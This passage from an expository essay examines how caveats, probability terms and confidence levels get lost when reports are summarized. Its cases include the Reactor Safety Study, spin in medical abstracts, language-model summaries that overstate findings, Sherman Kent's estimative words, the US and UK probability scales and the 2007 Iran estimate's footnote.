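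The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) stated in its executive summary that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to cause large numbers of deaths. A table listed a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident as 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles and 1 in 2 million for lightning.

The most important qualifications were in small print. A footnote explained that the comparison counted only deaths within a short time of the accident. Radiation can also cause fatal cancers years later, which the report discussed separately. It predicted that the increase in these cancers would be hard to detect, even after a large accident. Notes under the graphs estimated that the probabilities for nuclear accidents could be too high or too low by a factor of five, and the number of deaths by a factor of four. If both were off by that much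 in the same direction, the risk would be off by a factor of 20. The table containing the "1 in 5 billion" figure gave no range.

In 1977, after Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings about the study, particularly its executive summary, the commission appointed a review group chaired by Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The group called the summary "by far the most widely read part of the report" among the public and policymakers. It found that the summary didn't adequately indicate the full consequences of an accident or sufficiently emphasize how uncertain the probabilities were. Critics of the draft had often suggested changing "fatalities" in the summary's graphs to "early fatalities", which would have put the footnote's point in the graphs themselves. The study's staff did not respond, which the group considered an egregious failure.

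The group also objected that Rasmussen's staff had written the executive summary for the public, in a "generally soothing tone", rather than for busy decision makers. Like the Iraq white paper, it was partly an argument to the public presented as a summary.

The reviewers believed that the full study also greatly understated its margins of error, so moving the "factor of five" from the notes to the first paragraph would still have given readers too narrow a range. They couldn't tell how large the margins should have been, or even whether the estimated probability of a meltdown was too high or too low. The study's staff had too little data, used some incorrect statistical methods, and dealt inadequately with events that cause several failures at once.

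Readers who distrusted the summary would have had trouble checking it. The reviewers found it very difficult to follow a calculation through the report and complained of being sent from one appendix to another. About thirty pages on failures with a common cause appeared word for word in both the main report and an appendix. Another appendix referred readers to both places, with no note that the text was identical.

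In January 1979 the commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement of the Executive Summary". It explained in a policy statement, which its chairman Hendrie (1979) sent to Congress, that readers might have "misplaced confidence" in the estimates and get a more favorable impression of reactor risks, compared with other risks, than the study justified. The commission no longer regarded the study's overall estimate of accident risk as reliable, but still supported wider use of the method. It told its staff to distribute the study only with the reviewers' report and the policy statement.

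The commission itself had helped spread the mistake. Hendrie quotes its 1975 press release, which claimed that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely "to produce fatal accidents" than other human activities. The summary had compared accidents that kill large numbers of people. The press release left out that condition, so its claim also covers accidents that kill one person.

News reports of the withdrawal also dropped qualifications. On television, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* described the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as withdrawing its endorsement of "a 1975 report", without saying that this applied only to the executive summary. The headline of Science News' *Reactor-Safety Study Discredited by NRC* (1979) was equally broad. It had some basis, since the commission had also disowned the overall risk estimate, but it gave no hint that the commission wanted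 its staff to keep using the study's methods. The commission later called the study "a watershed event" for risk assessment in the nuclear industry.

*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compares the group's findings with reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute, argues that the study probably overstated the risk, and that if it understated it, it did so by a factor of less than four. If this is right, the summary's reassurance was justified, but readers still could not tell how shaky its basis was.

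### Clinicians who read abstracts

We can't tell from the reactor case how readers would have reacted to a more careful summary, because they saw only one version. Medical researchers have tested this with abstracts, the short summaries at the top of scientific papers. *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (Boutron, Altman and colleagues, 2014) describes the earliest randomized trial of this kind that a later review found. The trial studied "spin", which means reporting a result in a way meant to convince readers that a treatment works better than the data show.

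Boutron and colleagues selected published abstracts of cancer trials whose main result was not statistically significant and whose conclusions contained spin. They rewrote each abstract without the spin, then randomly assigned 150 clinicians to read an original and 150 to read a rewritten version. Clinicians who read an original rated the treatment's benefit 0.71 points higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 1.35, so the effect could be more than a point or close to zero.

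The clinicians who read the spin also rated the trial as less rigorous, by 0.59 points, and were more interested in reading the full article, by 0.77 points. Perhaps the enthusiastic conclusion made some of them suspicious. Reading the full article could have corrected their impression, but their interest doesn't show that they would have read it. The two groups did not differ significantly in how important they considered the trial or whether they thought another was necessary.

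The researchers in the experiment rewrote published abstracts to remove spin. The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* reported the opposite, that they had rewritten abstracts to add it. Someone who read only the news item might conclude that the experimenters had invented the spin.

The effects were larger among patients and caregivers who read health news. Boutron reports in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news* that spin raised their ratings of a treatment by 1.7 points for stories about preclinical studies, 1.8 for early trials without randomization, and 2.3 for late-stage randomized trials, where the average rating was 7.2 with spin and 4.9 without. The larger effects may come from the texts rather than the readers' lack of expertise, because the patients read news stories while the clinicians read abstracts.

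These trials measure the effect of spin where it already exists, so they can't show how often authors use it. Spin also includes added praise, not just omitted caveats, so an experiment that removed only a confidence level or a condition might find a smaller effect.

### Summaries by language models

More and more people now get their summaries from language models, which have no career or financial reasons to overstate results. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested ten models on 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles, though not every model summarized every text. They checked the resulting 4,900 summaries for conclusions broader than those in the source. A conclusion counted as broader if it replaced a specific or quantified group with a whole category, changed the past tense to the present, or turned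 a description into a recommendation.

One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. The summary omitted the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added a claim about safety.

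Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models with human experts by using NEJM Journal Watch, in which medical experts summarize research for other experts. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the original articles. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarized the same 100 articles, and their odds of drawing a broad conclusion were 4.85 times those of the experts (95 percent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

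In their abstract, Peters and Chin-Yee describe the models' summaries as "nearly five times more likely" than the experts' to contain broad conclusions. This overstates the result, because 4.85 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 20 percent of the experts' summaries had contained broad conclusions, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean 55 percent of the models' summaries did, less than three times as many. The overstatement is larger for LLaMA 3.3 70B, which they describe as 39 times more likely to generalize than the original abstracts. Depending on the prompt, 76 to 93 of its 100 summaries had broad conclusions, compared with 20 of the 100 original abstracts, which is a large increase but only about four- or fivefold.

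Peters and Chin-Yee also use a strict standard. One abstract stated that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. The change from past to present tense counts as an overgeneralization, although many readers would find it harmless. Peters and Chin-Yee counted departures from the source without judging whether the broader claims were justified, so some of those claims may have been correct.

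Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies made them more likely to draw a broad conclusion, with odds about 1.9 times those under a simple request. Anthropic's Claude was the exception. None of its three versions differed significantly from the original abstracts on this measure, and the request for accuracy seemed to help Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the one recent version that received all the prompts. The researchers suggest that training other models to give confident, helpful answers may have taught them to overstate findings, but they did not test this.

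The newest models in that study date from early 2025. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including small, newer ones such as GPT-5.4 nano and Claude 4.5 Haiku. The models were asked to rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and another model judged whether each rewrite was more or less certain than the original. When asked only to paraphrase a scientific finding, the models changed its certainty in 38 to 64 percent of cases. When they rewrote it as if for The New York Times, the highest rate was 75 percent. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it.

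The researchers also had models paraphrase their own paraphrases, which resembles how a finding moves up through the layers of a report. Claude 4.5 Haiku had raised the certainty of 20 percent of the radiology sentences after one round and 40 percent after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. Prompts that asked the models to preserve certainty reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

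The exact percentages may be imprecise, because certainty is hard to judge. The 129 people who rated a sample of the sentences agreed only weakly with one another, although the model used as the judge matched their average rating better than a typical individual did. Random mistakes by the judge would add to both the increases and the decreases, so they don't explain why increases were more common.

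Claude preserved the scope of findings in the 2025 study but often changed their certainty in the 2026 study. The studies tested different versions of Claude and measured different things, so these results don't necessarily conflict. A model can keep "in young people with type 2 diabetes" and still turn "may help" into "helps".

It is harder to say whether models are worse than people in general. The experts at NEJM Journal Watch write for other experts, and university press offices have more reason to exaggerate. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people exaggerate about 30 percent of scientific findings when passing them on through the media. That figure comes from different texts and methods, so it can't be compared directly with the models' rates. The 2026 test used single sentences, and its newer models were mostly small, so the largest current models might do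 better on a whole report.

### From clinicians to officials

The findings about texts probably carry over to government reports better than the findings about readers. Intelligence reports use "may", ranges and conditions just as scientific papers do, but they also contain dissents and confidence ratings, which the two studies of language models didn't test. A model might preserve an explicit label such as "low confidence" more reliably than a "may" in the middle of a sentence, or it might drop the label as a formality.

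A lost caveat could affect officials more or less than it affected Boutron's clinicians. The clinicians rated a treatment in an experiment, with no patient waiting for a decision. A senior official can question a briefer, who may supply the missing caveat. Officials may also have a policy to defend, and so may ignore a caveat that reaches them, as seems to have happened with Iraq's aluminum tubes. The clinicians had experience as authors, investigators or reviewers of trials, which should have helped them recognize a weak result. An official who reads about reactors one day and missiles the next may be more like the patients in this respect.

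The Reactor Safety Study is closer to officials' circumstances, since policymakers did read its summary. Lewis and colleagues reported that people had misused the study to judge whether the risk from reactors was acceptable, a judgment its authors had expressly declined to make. But nobody compared these readers with others who had seen a fuller summary.

The subjects officials deal with may make the problem worse when a model writes the summary. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier research on how models communicate risk that found they explain probabilities less often when the scenario is more severe or the user sounds anxious. An official who asks a model about a possible attack is probably describing a severe scenario and may well sound anxious.

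## Probability words, confidence levels and where they are defined

Even when "probably" survives every round of editing, it helps only if readers take it to mean roughly what the writer meant. Intelligence agencies have tried to ensure this by assigning fixed numerical ranges to a small set of words. The words fit in a headline or a key judgment, but the ranges usually appear elsewhere, often in a lower layer of the report or a separate document.

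### Sherman Kent and "serious possibility"

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies issued an estimate of whether the Soviet Union and its satellites would invade Yugoslavia. They concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". The Board of National Estimates had worked on the text. Sherman Kent, a member of the board, recounts in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that a few days after publication the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

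Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. Their answers ranged from a 20 to an 80 percent chance of an attack, although they had all approved the same sentence. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate. A follow-up estimate in 1951 still repeated the phrase and said that new military preparations gave it "added emphasis".

The planning staff read the caveat closely but still misunderstood it. The invasion never came. That would have mildly surprised a board member who thought the chance was 80 percent, but not one who thought it was 20. Because the phrase covered both probabilities, nobody could use the outcome to judge the estimate.

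Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to set fixed meanings for probability words. They first listed 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but decided that the evidence could never justify such fine distinctions. They then started again from the numbers and settled on five bands of odds.

| Kent's term | Probability | Resulting range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take 6 | 87–99% |
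| Probable | 75%, give or take 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take 5 | 2–12% |

Kent set "possible" apart from these five. He wanted analysts to use it only when something was neither certain nor impossible and they could not estimate the odds. At a racetrack, he wrote, it is possible for any horse to win, "even the one with three legs". He also banned adjectives in front of it. Under this rule, "serious possibility" makes no sense, because "possibility" means the analysts cannot estimate the odds and "serious" implies that they can.

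Some of Kent's colleagues wanted the scale printed inside the back cover of every estimate, while others laughed at it. Kent called his most thoughtful opponents "poets", as opposed to "mathematicians" like himself. The poets liked phrases such as "may well" because they suggest odds that the writer could not defend if asked. They also argued, and Kent admitted, that many readers are poets too and will take only a general impression from a carefully defined word.

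Kent gave up on the printed scale after Foster left and writers kept adding synonyms, which would have made the list too long for a back cover and too confusing for readers. "We believe" and "we estimate" had also come to mean "probably", and Kent expected "we judge" to do the same. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75 percent, then "we believe it is likely" should mean 0.75 × 0.75, or 56 percent. No writer intends that, so Kent proposed ignoring the opening verb whenever a probability word follows it.

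Kent's list is also relevant to the Iraq white paper of 2002, from which officials removed "we judge" for what they called stylistic reasons. If "we judge" meant "probably", they removed a statement of probability. But few readers in 2002 could have known this meaning, so they might not have learned much from the phrase if officials had kept it.

Government groups also defined the same words differently. Analysts who interpreted aerial photographs wrote "possible" when one explanation seemed more likely than the others, which Kent would have called "probable". An estimate writer who copied their "possible" into a report would have made the finding seem less likely than the analysts meant.

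In its introduction to the essay, the CIA concedes that Kent's efforts to quantify judgments "did not prevail". Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, counted 50 estimative words in key judgments from the 1950s to the 2000s. The most common by far was "will", appearing more than 700 times. Some of these uses may have been qualified by "probably", but "will" is not on Kent's scale.

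### The American and British scales

The United States and Britain now each have an official scale for probability words. The American scale is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Britain's Defence Intelligence developed a "probability yardstick" in the early 2000s, according to a UK government news story, and an updated version now applies across British intelligence assessment. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the current ranges.

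| US term | US range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% | Likely, or probable | About 55–75% |
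| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% |

The American and British scales agree closely at the top and differ most just below the middle. If analysts in both countries think there is a 42 percent chance of a coup, the Americans have to call it "unlikely", while the British call it a "realistic possibility". An official who receives both reports would probably think the British are more worried. Kent would have objected to the adjective in "realistic possibility", but the phrase has a defined range, which "serious possibility" never had.

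The American probability bands share endpoints, so a chance of exactly 20 percent could be "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The British bands have gaps between them, and none covers exactly 50 percent. These defects are minor, because few analysts could defend a distinction between 20 and 22 percent.

Neither scale seems to have changed since. Later amendments to the American directive require annual training and alter the position of the ombuds, an official who hears complaints about bias. The US Intelligence Community's website dates the latest revision to June 2023. ExecutiveGov's *DIA Issues 'Will to Fight' Analytic Guidance* describes Defense Intelligence Agency guidance that still refers analysts to the directive. Britain published its current page on March 24, 2025, and had not updated it by June 2026.

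The American directive specifies which probability words analysts must use but doesn't require them to print the corresponding ranges in their reports. Analysts must add a note only if they mix terms from the directive's two sets, such as "likely" and "highly probable", to explain that both sets use the same scale. A reader may therefore see "likely" in a key judgment and find its definition only in a separate directive. British assessments can include the probability yardstick, and under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025), analysts who use other probability words should define them in the assessment.

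The reader also has to trust that the writer used the scale. A former practitioner writing for The Cipher Brief, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, says that only a "tiny percentage" used the directive's framework, and that analysts often used "likely" and "unlikely" in the ordinary sense. This is one person's impression, but if it is accurate, a reader who looks up "likely" could be misled, because the word looks the same whether the analyst meant 55 to 80 percent or had no range in mind.

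### Brackets, pop-ups and tables

In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested where a definition must appear for readers to use it. They recruited 924 members of the public, more than half of them from Australia, and showed each person eight sentences from US intelligence reports. The sentences used four terms from the American directive: "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". One sentence predicted that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate.

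The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. The first group saw the official range in brackets beside the word, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". The second could see it in a pop-up by hovering over the word. The third could click a link to the full table, and the fourth had no ranges. Everyone then gave a lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability the report's authors intended.

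The researchers scored each answer by dividing the overlap between the participant's range and the official one by the total span of both. For example, if a participant thought "very unlikely" meant 1 to 15 percent and the official range was 5 to 20 percent, the overlap was 10 points (5 to 15) out of 19 (1 to 20), or 53 percent. Answers that did not overlap the official range got a negative score. The researchers also checked how often participants' best estimates fell inside the official range.

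| Where the range appeared | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| In brackets beside the word | 66% | 82% |
| In a pop-up | 40% | 65% |
| In a table, one click away | 39% | 64% |
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |

Most people with a pop-up or a table didn't use it. Of those with a link to the table, 47 percent opened it, for an average of two sentences out of eight. In the pop-up group, 46 percent said they had used it, for about half the sentences. The researchers had even told this group about the pop-up, because only 4 of 12 people in a pilot test had noticed it.

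Among participants who looked up a range at least once, the overlap was 49 percent with the pop-up and 44 percent with the table. Looking up ranges may have helped them, or the people who did so may already have been more careful. Their overlap was still well below that of the group with brackets, who could see every range without looking it up.

Participants in the bracket group had to say what "very unlikely" meant directly after reading "very unlikely (05–20%)", so they could have copied the answer, which makes their result less impressive. Surprisingly, 18 percent of their best estimates still fell outside the range. The experiment shows that people use a definition when they can't avoid seeing it, but it did not test whether doing so improves their decisions.

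The group without any definitions also did better than Kent's story might suggest, with 59 percent of best estimates inside the official range. This is partly because the ranges for "likely" and "unlikely" are each 25 points wide and so easy to hit, but readers clearly got some information from the words. Participants' estimates varied most for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and those who were better with numbers tended to match the official ranges more closely.

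Budescu and colleagues found similar results in 24 countries and 17 languages when they tested the probability terms in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. "Very likely" officially means a probability above 90 percent, but according to Fordham University, the vast majority of participants took it to mean around 70 percent. Adding numbers to the terms helped most with the most extreme ones, doubling the rate of correct readings.

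FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27 percent of the 10,000 participants understood the terms as the panel intended, and that 40 percent did when they saw the numbers. Wintle and colleagues give these figures as average rates of consistent answers, not shares of participants, so nearly every participant could have understood some terms and misunderstood others. Participants with a link to the table of definitions clicked on it only one time in eight. In a separate study by Budescu's group, the table did not improve understanding. Answers matched the official meaning 19 percent of the time with the table, 21 percent without it, and 30 percent when the numbers were in the sentence.

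The IPCC's overlapping ranges are part of the reason so many people missed a number printed in front of them. "Likely" means anything above 66 percent, so it includes everything that is "very likely" or "virtually certain", but many readers might assume that it stops where "very likely" begins. Budescu and colleagues also found that people's readings varied with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. Someone who thinks the panel exaggerates may understand "above 90 percent" and still answer 70, and no change of format will remove that kind of disagreement.

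The order of the word and the number also matters. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment in which Jenkins and colleagues asked people to name an outcome that fitted a given probability. People who read "unlikely" often chose an outcome at the extreme end of the range or beyond it, as if "unlikely" meant "never happens". Adding "[20% chance]" after the word did not remove this tendency. When the number came first, as in "20% chance [unlikely]", the answers were spread fairly evenly above and below the correct one. This suggests that Wintle's experiment should perhaps have put the number first and the word in brackets.

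Putting the range in the sentence has another advantage that none of these experiments measured, which is that anyone who copies "likely (55–80%)" into a briefing also copies the definition unless they deliberately delete it. Kent's office once took a stronger precaution with tables it had to produce showing how another country might someday divide its nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. The office printed a notice across the tables in red, forbidding anyone to use them without the full cautionary text.

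### The case against numbers

Agencies still prefer words, even if numbers in the sentence work best. The usual reason, given by the UK government, is that most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data, so "55%" would look more precise than it is. A reader could reasonably assume that someone had calculated it.

This is a good argument against single figures like 55 percent, but a weaker one against ranges. "Likely (55–80%)" is no more precise than the definition the yardstick or the directive already gives the word. The British government publishes the ranges so that readers will connect them with the words, and it is hard to see why printing the two side by side would be more misleading than printing them on separate pages.

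The writer in The Cipher Brief complains that the American scale requires analysts to work in 5-point steps, which he says no one can do when predicting human behavior. The bands are actually 4 to 25 points wide. His complaint is more accurate at the boundaries between bands, since an analyst choosing between "likely" and "very likely" must decide whether the chance is above 80 percent. Words without numbers also have boundaries, but they are harder to see. The writer himself defines "quite unlikely" as "less than 30 percent of the time".

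Another objection is that people are bad at producing probabilities. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reviews studies in which people's intuitive numerical estimates were overconfident, meaning that the things they predicted happened less often than their numbers implied. Their estimates were also sometimes inconsistent with one another. But an overconfident analyst will be overconfident in words too. If she writes "90 percent" for a hundred judgments and only 70 prove correct, someone can show her the error, which nobody could do if she had written "there is every reason to expect" instead.

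ODNI tells analysts to state likelihood, timing and outcome clearly so that others can check their accuracy later. Its scale allows only a rough check. If an analyst calls a hundred events "likely", between 55 and 80 of them should happen.

Words can also influence a decision in ways that numbers don't. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which nearly three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when there was "some possibility" that it would be effective as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although a control group had given both phrases the same probability. The first phrase makes people think about the treatment working, and the second about it failing. Kent had noticed a similar problem. Kent's scale uses "probably not" for a 30 percent chance, but he feared that this would sound much too reassuring if the event was dangerous. He thought such cases needed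 a few extra words, though a number would do the same job in less space.

Wintle and colleagues also describe a trial in a working intelligence unit. From 2004 to 2011, a Canadian division managed by Barnes added scores out of ten to its probability words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Analysts at first resisted the numbers, especially percentages, because they thought readers would mistake them for scientific measurements. Barnes reported that people got used to the numbers and paid closer attention to the judgments. He was describing his own project, and there was no comparable unit without numbers, so his account is stronger evidence that an agency can use numbers than that using them helps.

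Some risks remain even with a range. A headline writer can cut "55–80%" to "up to 80%", just as the editor did with the Ruritanian missile's range. A number is also easier than a word to put in a spreadsheet and multiply by other numbers, and someone who does this may forget it began as an opinion. The experiments with brackets did not test these risks, because participants only had to interpret a sentence. They also did not test senior officials with a policy to defend.

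### Why analytic confidence travels badly

Likelihood has an agreed scale from 0 to 100 percent, but analytic confidence has only three labels, "high", "moderate" and "low", which the American directive doesn't define. ODNI explains that confidence may depend on logic, the quantity and quality of the sources, and how well the analysts understand the topic. It gives no rule for combining these factors into a label.

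American agencies have used different criteria to set confidence levels. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources, but some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, or whether an enemy might be deceiving them. So "moderate confidence" could mean different things at different agencies. Analysts also seemed to choose "moderate" by default, which gives readers little reason to pay attention to the label.

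The UK government uses a more explicit method, in which analysts use an evaluation tool to rate a judgment in three categories: the information behind it, the rigor of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. They then choose a single overall rating. The tool makes ratings more consistent, but the reader of a summary still can't tell which category led to the rating. Suppose analysts have low confidence that a factory makes missiles because they have only one blurred photograph, and low confidence that a government will survive the year because its allies change sides every week. Another photograph might settle the first question, but no intelligence collected today could settle the second.

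The British system therefore adds a written statement that explains where the uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how analysts could reduce it. An official needs this statement to decide whether to wait for more information. Because it is much longer than the label, someone shortening the report is likely to cut it first.

"Low confidence" is easy to mistake for "probably false", because in everyday speech a person with little confidence in a claim doubts it. Suppose analysts say that an attack is 70 percent likely and that they have low confidence in this judgment. They expect a satellite image tomorrow. If it shows troops near the border, they will raise the probability to 90 percent. If it doesn't, they will lower it to 50 percent. They consider the two results equally likely, so today's figure is the average:

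0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70 percent.

New evidence can easily change this estimate, as it did for the coin flipped only 10 times. But the analysts still think the attack will probably happen, and even the less alarming image would lower the chance only to 50 percent.

The probability and confidence scales look too much alike, since both run from low to high and both describe how sure somebody is. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for the probability of a judgment and letters for the analyst's confidence in the sources, which made the two hard to mix up. The agency later ended the trial.

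After senior readers complained about confusing confidence statements, Robert Cardillo, the deputy director of national intelligence, issued guidance in 2013 that the most important reports should state likelihood and confidence separately. ODNI extended the rule to all agencies in 2015, barring reports from giving a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. In 2007, the agencies judged with "low confidence" that Iran "probably" had imported fissile material, a statement that would break this rule today.

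Separate sentences probably reduce confusion for someone who reads both, but they also make it easier to quote one without the other. A supporter of military action can accurately quote "an attack is likely" and leave out the next sentence, "the agencies have low confidence in this judgment", while an opponent can accurately quote only the second. The bracket experiments suggest the opposite approach, because readers did best when the two pieces of information stood together. However, those experiments tested a word and its definition, which readers have less trouble telling apart than a likelihood and a confidence level.

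Some judgments have a confidence level but no stated likelihood. In the 2002 Iraq estimate, the agencies had low confidence in their ability to assess whether Saddam Hussein would share weapons with al-Qaeda. They were rating their ability to answer the question, so readers could not infer from the rating which answer the agencies thought more likely.

One proposed remedy combines the two measures. Jackisch (2026), in *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*, would have analysts begin with the base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened in comparable cases. Their confidence would then determine how far their own judgment could move the estimate away from it. Suppose that 20 percent of similar crises have led to war, but the analysts who know this crisis best would say 80 percent. If low confidence gives their view a weight of one quarter, the result is

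0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 20 = 35 percent,

which is "unlikely" on the American scale. If high confidence gives it three quarters, the result is 65 percent, or "likely". The weights here are only an illustration.

Under this method, low confidence can lower an estimate from probable to improbable. A reader who takes "low confidence" to mean "probably false" is therefore sometimes making a reasonable correction. But if the analysts have already lowered their estimate because the evidence is weak, the reader counts that weakness twice. A single combined figure avoids that mistake and leaves no separate confidence label to drop or misquote. However, an official could not learn from "35 percent" alone whether the analysts expect a better estimate tomorrow.

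## What annexes, footnotes and recorded dissents do

Besides defining terms, annexes and footnotes let experts check a claim, preserve disagreements, keep secrets out of the most widely circulated pages, and give authors a record that they disclosed a weakness. These are good reasons to put material below the summary, but each use can leave someone who reads only the summary worse informed.

The 1,500 source notes in the 2007 Iran estimate let an analyst with the right clearance trace a sentence back to the intelligence behind it. A senator can skip the notes without losing anything if someone else checks them and corrects the summary when the intelligence doesn't support a claim. If nobody does, the notes may only make the claim look well supported.

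Moving a disagreement from the summary to a footnote or annex can help agencies finish a joint report. The summary then gives the majority view without qualification, and the minority still has its objection in writing. But people who read only the summary may never learn of the objection, as happened with the uranium dissent on page 84 of the Iraq estimate. When ODNI (2007) released the Iran judgments, it promised to display differences between agencies prominently in the key judgments and to explain the reasons for them.

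Caveats are harder to include in a summary when the reason for doubting a source is itself secret. "Our only source heard this from the minister's driver" would help readers judge the claim, but it would also help the minister's security service find the source. The writers can put that sentence in a classified annex, or give a warning in the summary that is too vague to help much.

Recording a weakness somewhere in a report mainly protects the authors. They can truthfully say later that they mentioned it, and they then have less reason to put it where people will notice.

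### The footnote to the Iran estimate

The first key judgment of the Iran estimate was that Iran had "halted its nuclear weapons program" in fall 2003. A footnote defined this program as weapon design and related work, plus any secret uranium conversion or enrichment. It excluded the enrichment that Iran had declared as civil.

Two months later, Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, explained to senators why the exclusion mattered. In the transcript, Iran Watch's *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Hearing* (2008), he says a nuclear weapon requires fissile material, a means of delivery and a warhead. Fissile material is the hardest to produce, and Iran's declared enrichment would eventually make that possible. Without the footnote, a reader could conclude that Iran had given up on the bomb, when the judgment meant that Iran had stopped its secret weapons work but was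 openly making progress on the hardest step.

Much of the early reaction ignored the footnote. The Los Angeles Times headline *Iran's nuclear ambitions on hold, U.S. agencies conclude* suggested a general halt, although the article noted that getting weapons-grade material was the main obstacle. The day after the estimate's release, Senator Dorgan (2007) said in a speech headed *National Intelligence Estimate* that Iran had "abandoned" its program. The estimate had said "halted", which allowed for a restart, and it warned in the same sentence that Iran was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons.

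Critics who had noticed the footnote objected to its position. The Heritage Foundation's *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate* complained that the agencies had buried an "extremely narrow definition" there. John Bolton, a former ambassador to the United Nations, asked why the halt was in the first sentence if it was not the most important point. Treverton considers Bolton's criticism overheated but "not wrong", and blames the National Intelligence Council's rules, which told analysts to call attention to changed assessments. The assessment had changed since 2005, when the agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons (Carnegie Endowment, 2007). Many readers then assumed that the newest finding was also the most important.

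At the Senate hearing in February 2008, McConnell defended the presentation, saying the agencies had put the footnote on the front page "so everybody would see it". But he also said he would have changed "a thing or two", and would have opened with a small diagram showing which parts of the program had stopped and which continued. Senator Evan Bayh's summary of the estimate was that Iran had suspended only one of the three components. McConnell agreed, and said the full key judgments and the 140-page body made that point. Very few of the people who had misunderstood the estimate were allowed to read the body. Bayh then complained that only one footnote clarified this, and asked how the agencies could present their findings with more balance. McConnell called this "a challenge" and repeated that he would do some things differently.

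By January 2009 McConnell was calling the presentation "my mistake". According to Iran Watch's *Media Roundtable with National Intelligence Director Mike McConnell (Excerpts)* (2009), he still stood by the conclusions, but said the agencies had written the key judgments for people who already knew the background. He said that if he had expected to publish them, he would have begun with the three components of a weapons program and highlighted that Iran was still producing fissile material and building missiles.

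McConnell, who had approved the estimate, was not quite accurate either when he explained it from memory. He told reporters that Iran had halted the design of a warhead and that everything else continued. But the footnote's definition also covered secret enrichment, which he had told the Senate was part of the halt.

The agencies could have rewritten the judgments before releasing them, but the Iraq white paper had made that risky. The new finding contradicted public statements by both McConnell and the president, so they felt they had to publish it. If the public wording differed from the classified wording, critics could accuse them of manipulation. Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, recalled that the text came back with changes no bigger than "happy" to "glad". A rule meant to prevent another misleading white paper had forced officials to publish a text written for experts.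 According to the Carnegie Endowment, Congress had asked for an unclassified summary along with the estimate, so officials had some warning.

Bayh thought the estimate had made diplomacy harder and noted that Russia had begun supplying Iran with nuclear fuel almost immediately afterwards. McConnell replied that Iran had accepted strict controls on the fuel and that Russia and China had just agreed to new sanctions. The diplomatic campaign continued, though the estimate may have slowed it.

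The footnote was already on the same page as the claim, but readers had no reason to look up a phrase as familiar as "nuclear weapons program", so moving the footnote closer would not have been enough. One reprint of the text that ODNI released puts the definition in square brackets inside the sentence, which is harder to miss but inserts 41 words after a clause of 15. Avoiding the phrase would have been simpler: "Iran halted its secret work on nuclear weapons in 2003 but continues to enrich uranium openly, which is the hardest part of building a bomb." A headline writer could cut the second half, but "secret work" would still suggest that there was other work.

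### The annex to the Russia assessment

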